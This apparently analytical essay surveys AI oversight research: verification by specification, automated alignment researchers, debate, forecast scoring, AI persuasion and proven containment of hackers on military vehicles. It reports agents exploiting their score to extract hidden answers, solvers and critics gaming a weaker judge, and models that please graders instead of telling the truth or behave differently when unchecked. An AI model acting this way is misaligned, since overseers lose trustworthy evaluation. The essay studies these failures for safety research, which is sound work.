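Reading specifications instead of programs saves effort only if specifications are easier to read correctly. They are often much shorter. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the theorem's statement has one. Epoch describes a recent result on one of Erdős's problems whose 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. A reader who trusts the checker can skip those lines.

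A specification also lasts longer than the program it describes, so checking it can save time even if it takes longer than checking the program once. Suppose a reviewer needs ten hours to check a specification and five to check a program. If agents rewrite the program 50 times in a year, reading each version takes 250 hours, while checking the specification still takes ten. This argument is strong for rewrites that only make a program faster, but weaker for the rest because, as Lahiri notes, most software development consists of changing existing code, and many changes are meant to alter what the program does.

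On the other side, *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists translation among the tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, since to verify a translated paragraph you have to translate it yourself. It adds that having a second model do the check is circular if checking is as hard as solving. A formal specification is a translation of what somebody wanted, so a careful reviewer has to work out what it should contain before comparing that with what is there. Otherwise the reviewer won't notice that the clause about other accounts is missing.

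Short statements can also mislead because they rely on definitions. A theorem about sorted lists might take one line, but it depends on somebody's definition of "sorted", and if that definition is wrong, so is every theorem that uses it. *MathAtlas* notes that earlier measures of faithfulness did not cover definitions, so its benchmark of 200 hand-labelled items includes them. Stating Fermat's theorem takes little more than whole numbers and powers, which Lean's users have tested thousands of times, but a specification for new software usually needs definitions that nobody has used before.

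Many users can't read formal specifications. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) observes that AI agents increasingly write code to act for people with little or no programming experience. Those people can answer the kind of question TiCoder asks, but each answer settles only one example, and a formal specification is valuable because it covers every input.

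The TiCoder study comes closest to testing whether a specification is easier to review than a program, but it only compared people judging code with and without the help of examples. Until someone compares the two directly, the safest expectation is that reviewing a specification will be much easier where the goal is simple to describe and hard to achieve, as with a theorem, a sorting program or a data format. The advantage disappears where describing the goal is most of the work. Lahiri asks what a formal condition on the output of a machine learning pipeline would even mean. For a pipeline meant to make a model honest, the specification would have to define honesty, and a reviewer would probably find the training code easier to check than that definition.

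## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Nobody can yet write a usable specification of honesty, but this might not matter if AI systems that became good at checkable tasks also became good at the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will make this happen. People could also split hard questions into parts until each part is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues regard these two approaches as the leading ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and argue that both have unsolved problems.

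### Why good scores don't settle it

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which people care about, from the training proxy, an easier task that developers train on instead. For example, developers might want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learned to predict those results might well have learned what makes models honest. But measuring whether the skill carried over would require grading the model's experiments, and if people could do that reliably, they wouldn't need the proxy.

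Suppose developers train two models on the same graded answers. One learns to give the true answer, and the other learns to give whatever the graders would accept. The two models give the same answers wherever the graders are right, so testers can't tell them apart with such questions, however many they ask. The models differ only where the graders are wrong, and there the graders would mark the truthful model down.

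Models already write well, although nobody can specify what makes writing good. Bowkis and colleagues don't count this as transfer from checkable tasks, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers train models on those judgements.

### Agents with a score to climb

The best evidence for transfer comes from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents that propose a fix for a fault in a model, train the model, check the score and try again. Chen and colleagues ran these agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

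Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so they couldn't score well by fixing a single benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero.

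The agents raised the scores for all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods nearly always helped in Petri, an automated multi-turn audit, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

Skill therefore carried over from several measures of a fault to other measures of the same fault. Chen and colleagues call all these measures proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not test whether the fixes survive long further training on other tasks. They also note that agents have no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their paper's title claims success only on "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can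 Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

The 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, and the score had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them would appear to close about 63%. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and agents searching for methods at about $4 an hour.

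Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When an agent has a score to improve, it can apparently make up for poor judgement about what to try by making many attempts.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, and the released model scored 72%. This setup looks more like the future problem of weaker systems aligning stronger ones, but the capability gap was just two points on a general index (156 against 158), and the audit covered only the ten faults.

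### When the score contains the answers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already tried agents on weak-to-strong supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Anthropic introduced the project in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, asking whether models could help align themselves. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a task of judging chat replies. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

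The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the known answers behind the score guided their search.

Some agents used the score to extract the answers. They submitted a set of predictions, changed one uncertain answer, submitted the set again and compared the scores. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Some of the shortcuts in maths and code also passed the team's tests on different or harder problems, so a second set of graded questions won't always expose a shortcut.

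Wen and colleagues ran a fairer test by applying two methods found on chat replies to maths and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. One worked on both, and the other failed on code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They may be right, but Leike's plan depends on this kind of transfer, which these results leave in doubt.

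### Agents with no score to climb

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it research questions that came without a score. They took the questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

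The graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas resembled those the original authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader compared to "proof by example". Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

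The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft during self-review. These reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human graders made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Finding flaws therefore didn't lead to fixing them, which matters because many oversight plans aim to build better critics. It is also unclear how good these critics were, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

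The study is small, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have influenced the study's design. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but newer models have appeared since.

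Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers in one study and failed badly in the other, so the underlying model can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the task it failed had no score, but the studies differed in other ways too. Chen and colleagues' agents could run an experiment in half an hour and repeat it hundreds of times, while the agents in the other study had to produce a whole paper.

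The research-reproduction test of 12 models is a reason not to conclude too much from a failed paper. The researcher asked the models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an early experiment on AI debate, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures were subtle, such as a missing minus sign that turned two opponents into partners.

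Research judgement may also be improving while still falling below the bar. However, the researcher could count requirements only because the experiment was already published and anyone could work out what a correct version needed. Nobody has such a list for choosing which experiment to run. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, and the graders' scores might show this partial progress.

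### Training against a judge

Developers can use a list of 14 requirements as a rubric and reward a model for each one it satisfies. This works as long as somebody knows what belongs on the list. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that attempts to make automatic grading more reliable often bring human experts back in to design rubrics and select data. Human judgement is then needed to write the rubric instead of to grade the work.

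Developers can also have one model grade another without a rubric. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this on competition-style maths in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and the researchers could measure its mistakes against an answer key they kept out of training. During training, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

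They then added a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. With the critic, the judge could still tell right from wrong for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two-point gain in best accuracy, because without a key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

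The critic could also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also cut detailed critiques short. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of such training unless developers restrict the players. On maths they could use the answer key to check whether a restriction worked. Without a key, developers would still notice a critic that won nearly every time, but probably not one that won slightly too often.

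### How debate narrows a question to one step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed overseeing AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose one debater claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and the other denies it. The judge has no time to add up the list, so the first debater must state the total of each half. If the two totals don't add up to 50,000, the judge can see that at once. If they do and the claim is false, at least one of the totals must be false, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge can therefore catch a false claim without adding up the list, wherever the error is.

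Debate works for checking a sum because a false total always has a false part that the opponent can find. On other questions, a dishonest debater may be able to construct a persuasive argument too tangled for anyone to point to the flaw, and researchers have designed more elaborate versions of debate to deal with this. The last step may also be a matter of judgement that the judge can't look up, such as how much an experiment on one model shows about another. The uncertain parts of a safety assessment also don't add up like numbers, because their errors overlap.

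### What the debate experiments found

Early work used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra described in 2021. Non-experts work with a model on questions that experts can answer, and researchers measure how close the non-experts come to the experts. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran such experiments in 2022. In reading-comprehension tests the same year, short debates failed to help judges. Later studies found gains when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but smaller or no gains when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters passing on information, which is easier than helping a judge evaluate it.

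In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known questions about science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half the judges started out with the wrong general belief. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

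| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, asked about a related question after the debate | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is larger than chance would usually produce, but their accuracy started at 41.3% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so this effect could account for more than half of the gain. The judges ended up only about 8 points above guessing, and weighted voting about 15 points above.

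In these experiments, the related questions come closest to testing transfer. After reading a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to these questions, but the improvement was not statistically significant in their own test.

Models gained less from debate than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. But both models in the table were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because the models already knew many of the answers, an advantage they would lose on a question nobody has answered.

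*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing one adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, for people who already held mainstream beliefs. This is a little disappointing, because overseers would most like debate to help people whose starting beliefs are wrong.

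Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three pairs, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no difference on the other two.

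The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. For example, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. When the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first objection had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule and leave open whether the result holds for fuzzier work. I doubt it would hold fully, because a judge with nothing to check can only decide whom to believe.

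An alternative to debate is *disagreement resolution*, in which two advisers settle their differences step by step and the judge reads how they did it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The gain for the weakest judges is encouraging for cases where the judge is far less capable than the advisers. But if the advisers are two copies of one model, they may make the same mistake, and the judge would then see no disagreement.

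The human judges' weaknesses matter too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits and gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study probably overstates the problem for a real debate, because the other side's speeches were not changed to answer the trick and the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. In a real debate the opponent could point out a fallacy, but the side using the trick could also adapt, and training would reward whichever tricks still worked.

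### Standing in for a task nobody can grade

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, which they needed to measure accuracy. The gains therefore don't show directly what debate or training would do on a question that nobody can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes.

One test uses questions that experts can grade but non-experts can't. It separates a truthful model from one that pleases its graders. Researchers would train both models on non-experts' grades, then look at the questions the non-experts got wrong. On those questions, the truthful model would give the experts' answers, and the other would repeat the non-experts' mistakes. But the test can't reveal mistakes that the experts share, and experts aren't very consistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed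 on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

The other substitute is research that people finished after a model's training data end. The model can't have memorised the result, and the researchers know how the project turned out. They could give an agent the notes and code from the first half of a project and compare what it does next with what people did. Few projects are recent enough to test the newest models this way, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using older models, because more research is new to them. The answer key would still be what people believed when the project ended, so a model that doubted the aether would have scored badly on a test built from physics papers from 1880. These tests would also leave out questions that people haven't settled, such as whether a powerful model would seize control if it could.

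Neither substitute answers the question alone, but together they allow a better test than any experiment so far. Researchers would choose a training method using only tasks that ordinary people can grade. They would then apply it, unchanged and without access to a score, to tasks that only graduates can grade, and then to tasks that only leading experts can grade. The key result would be how fast success falls as the graders' disadvantage grows. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which four oversight games, including debate, all became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

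If success fell from 95% to 90% to 80% over three such steps, people should expect less than 80% on the next one, where nobody can grade the result. If it stayed at 95%, the method would deserve more trust. Either way, the last step is an extrapolation, and it would fail if the model behaved differently once it recognised that nobody could check its work.

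## Delayed consequences and strategic advice

Measuring how far an AI system's skill carries over to other tasks requires someone who can eventually grade its answers. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for the advice governments and companies most want, such as what effects a policy will have over ten years or what to do next.

Suppose a health ministry wants fewer respiratory infections and has money for one programme. An AI adviser recommends air filters in schools over a vaccination campaign. The ministry installs the filters, and ten years later infections are 12% lower. The ministry still cannot easily tell whether the advice was good. The result came too late to help it decide whether to trust the adviser in the meantime. Nobody saw what the vaccination campaign would have done. The ministry also made this choice only once, so it cannot average over many similar cases.

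These obstacles often occur together, but each can occur alone. An investor who buys a thirty-year bond waits a long time for the result but can look up what other investments earned. A surgeon soon knows whether a patient recovered but never learns how the same patient would have done after a different operation, although a hospital with thousands of similar patients can assign operations at random and compare the groups. Someone who bets that two countries will sign a treaty by Friday knows by the weekend whether the bet won and what the opposite bet would have paid, but one win is weak evidence of skill.

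### How many decisions it takes to judge an adviser

Delay would matter less if one result were enough. Suppose a government is willing to rely on an adviser who is right 90% of the time, but not on one who is right 70% of the time. It wants at most a 5% chance of accepting the worse adviser and an 80% chance of accepting the better one. By the usual normal approximation, the number of independent decisions it needs is

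((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.7))² ≈ 25.3,

or 26 after rounding up. (The normal curve has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842.)

A government that made two such decisions a year, each taking five years to show results, would need about 18 years to see all 26 results. Developers would have replaced the AI system many times by then, so the record would describe an adviser that nobody used any more.

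The number of decisions needed grows quickly as the difference in advisers' accuracy shrinks. Telling an adviser who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes about 500 decisions. Related decisions provide less evidence than independent ones, because an unexpected change in the price of oil could make several go wrong at once. If decisions come in groups of five whose results have a correlation of 0.5, the government needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many.

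All this assumes that the government can eventually tell whether each piece of advice was right, which it usually can't without seeing the alternative.

### Scoring forecasts

Optimists would get results sooner by asking the adviser for forecasts. An adviser that recommends air filters could also estimate the probability that school absences will fall by a tenth before next spring. It could make dozens of such forecasts a year, and a program could score each one once the outcome was known.

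The score has to reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is *q* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

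which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Somebody who believes in a 70% chance expects 0.21 from an honest forecast and 0.30 from claiming certainty. A rule that used the plain distance between *p* and *o* would not be proper, because the honest forecast would then cost 0.42 on average and the claim of certainty only 0.30.

AI systems have become very good at questions that people can score in this way. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

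Professionals still did slightly better than bots in a more careful comparison. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

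In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a frozen baseline. The objection is fair, and the institute plans to collect new predictions this autumn.

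Some of the benchmark's questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten that price by August. An AI system could therefore look very skilled on these questions by copying the price.

All these results concern short horizons. The cup covered four months, and the questions in the spring comparison resolved by May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved ForecastBench questions also skew towards the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

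In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster a question much like the health ministry's. Within five minutes, it gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It reasoned sensibly that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that people might not keep using nasal sprays, and that a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. Nobody can score the forecast until 2040, and even then it may be impossible, as the AI noted, because the US does not routinely count colds.

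Developers can avoid the wait by testing AI systems on past events, provided the systems have no information about the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) questions several claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests, because search results and training data can leak the answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. Even this experiment would cover only one stretch of history, in which the same few wars and recessions would affect most of the answers.

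### Forecasting what a decision would cause

Decision makers need more than good forecasts of events to choose between options. A human forecaster argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that people can do little with the probability of one outcome alone, because they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that.

The ministry's adviser could forecast the result of each option. Suppose it gives filters a 60% chance of cutting infections by a tenth and vaccination a 45% chance. The ministry chooses filters, so only the forecast for filters can be scored. If the adviser believed that vaccination had a 75% chance, scoring would not reveal it. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to be honest about an option that nobody will take. The ministry could restore the incentive by sometimes choosing at random and giving those cases extra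 weight in the scoring, but few governments would choose a pension reform at random.

Honest forecasts can mislead too. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election, when a bad economy may be the reason they win. Some invented figures make the effect clear:

| | Recession at the election | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 50% | 50% |
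| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

The economy is then bad after 60% of opposition victories and 30% of government victories. A forecaster who reports those two figures is accurate, even though the opposition does not harm the economy.

Forecasting the cases with and without a recession separately would remove the error. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 cases, which is far too many for a panel of people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. A person or an AI system still has to identify the factors that matter.

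It is also unclear how good AI systems are at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute now uses Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can quickly reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, as often as they like. Applying the results to governments, though, requires assuming that predicting the effects of decisions is harder than predicting events by about as much in the real world as in the game.

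The ministry could install filters in 100 of 200 towns, chosen at random, and compare school absences after a year. The result would be good evidence about absences over one year but weaker evidence about infections over ten. Some decisions, such as whether to join a currency union, can't be tested this way because a country can't join only in part.

Decisions with few precedents are especially hard to advise on. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little. According to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and this summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics during 2026. Some experts see these misses as one large shared error rather than a fault in the method. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because many misses with the same cause provide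 little more evidence than a single miss.

### Checking advice for consistency

People can check some things about advice before any result arrives. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a recession at 40%, and the chance that unemployment rises at 60% in a recession and 10% otherwise. The overall chance that unemployment rises must then be

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%.

If the adviser claims 50% elsewhere in the same report, a program can flag the contradiction without any knowledge of the economy. *Telling the Future* finds that AI agents still sometimes misapply probability, so such a program would catch real errors. Start-ups already promote tools that cross-check assumptions about linked events, such as oil prices and the war in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Cunningham suggests a looser version for insurance, in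 which a model would check whether a decision is consistent with close precedents.

But advice can be consistent and wrong. An adviser who put the chance of a recession at 5%, and kept the other two figures, would have to put the chance of rising unemployment at 12.5%. These forecasts would pass a program's consistency check just as 40% and 30% would, although the two pairs could lead to very different budgets. Advice that agrees with precedent can also be wrong, since a new decision can repeat an old mistake. Many strategic decisions have no close precedent.

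### Plans with a certificate

A plan can also come with a proof. *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, sets out the May 2026 thesis of a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. The programme aims, among other things, to develop planning tools whose recommendations "come with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model".

Suppose the ministry's clinics hold 2,000 doses of a vaccine and receive 1,000 more each week, and its model assumes that weekly demand never exceeds 1,150. The stock then falls by at most 150 a week, leaving at least 200 doses after 12 weeks, so a checker can certify today that the clinics won't run out in that time. If an outbreak pushes demand to 1,400, the doses will run out after five weeks, even though the proof is correct. The monitoring that Ammann recommends would flag the problem after the first week, leaving four weeks to find more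 doses.

This is a good way to run a supply chain, where similar decisions recur and people can use records to correct the model. It does not settle whether the ministry should have chosen vaccination.

Ammann's safety specifications can include a comparison with doing nothing. For a model *m* and an acceptable increase in risk *δ*, the checker would have to establish that

P(harm | plan, *m*) − P(harm | do nothing, *m*) ≤ *δ*.

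The model estimates the risk of both the plan and doing nothing, which allows a comparison that nobody can observe. The comparison is useful only if the model is right about what would happen if the government did nothing. Suppose *δ* is 1%, the plan carries a 5% risk, and doing nothing actually carries a 2% risk. If the model puts the risk of doing nothing at 6%, the plan will pass, although it adds three percentage points of risk.

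Ammann has a more modest aim for scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy. She writes that such models may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency" because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Software might check, for example, that the parts of an economic model use the same definitions and that no assumption contradicts another. This would make models easier to audit, but two consistent models can support opposite policies. A tax cut might mainly raise investment in one and prices in the other. So even a programme built around proof does not promise to prove the models correct on the long-term policy questions that sceptics have in mind.

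### Whether people can judge the advice instead

When no check can settle whether advice is good, people have to read it and judge the argument. This works only if good advice tends to convince them more than bad advice does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that it does in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The team was mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

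In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters still trailed the AI after sixteen hours of paid preparation, half of it with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

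The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. These are correlations between a few averages, so they don't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion.

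Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The experiments don't measure whether people accept bad advice, because the policy positions had no agreed right answer. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers rather than ministers with expert staff. AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a government may act on advice within a week.

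The ministry could limit its adviser to short, slow answers. That removed AI's advantage in the experiment, but participants felt they had learned less. Or it could check each factual claim before anyone read the advice, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with an automated system that extracted claims and searched the web. This would remove many false statements but would not guarantee a balanced argument. An adviser could support air cleaning with thirty true facts and leave out the ultraviolet trial. A minister who had never heard of the trial would find nothing false in the advice.

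## Whether proven limits on action can stand in for checked values

The health ministry can't easily check whether its AI adviser's recommendations are good, and it would find it even harder to check what the adviser is trying to achieve. In such cases, people who favour proof fall back on proving limits on what an AI system can do, leaving its values unchecked. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, David Dalrymple, who led the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is also unsafe but which engineers put to use inside a containment vessel.

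Engineers have already tested proven boundaries on real vehicles, though with human hackers inside the boundary instead of an AI system.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to test whether machine-checked proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a "red team" of professional hackers was given six weeks at the start with each vehicle, its documents and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with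 room for two pilots, or sent it anywhere.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it had none of the memory errors hackers often exploit, that it would discard any message without valid credentials, and that it would act on every valid message that reached it. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

The next test was harder because it left unverified software on the quadcopter, as engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. The main computer now ran seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) proven to let programs in separate compartments affect each other only through channels the designers have allowed. One compartment held the verified software and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. The researchers gave the red team complete control of the Linux compartment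 and six weeks to get out of it, but the team failed. When it attacked from inside the compartment during a flight, it destroyed the camera program without affecting the flight.

In February 2017 the Little Bird flew around some hills in Arizona with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The pilot never touched the controls. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the hackers had lost comprehensively. That is the project's own account, and attackers at a conference have much less time than six weeks. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

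This is good evidence for the fallback. The red team were in the position of an untrusted AI system, with full control inside a compartment and a strong incentive to get out, and nobody needed to check their intentions. The proof would also apply to a cleverer attacker, as long as its assumptions held.

### What the proofs cost and what they left out

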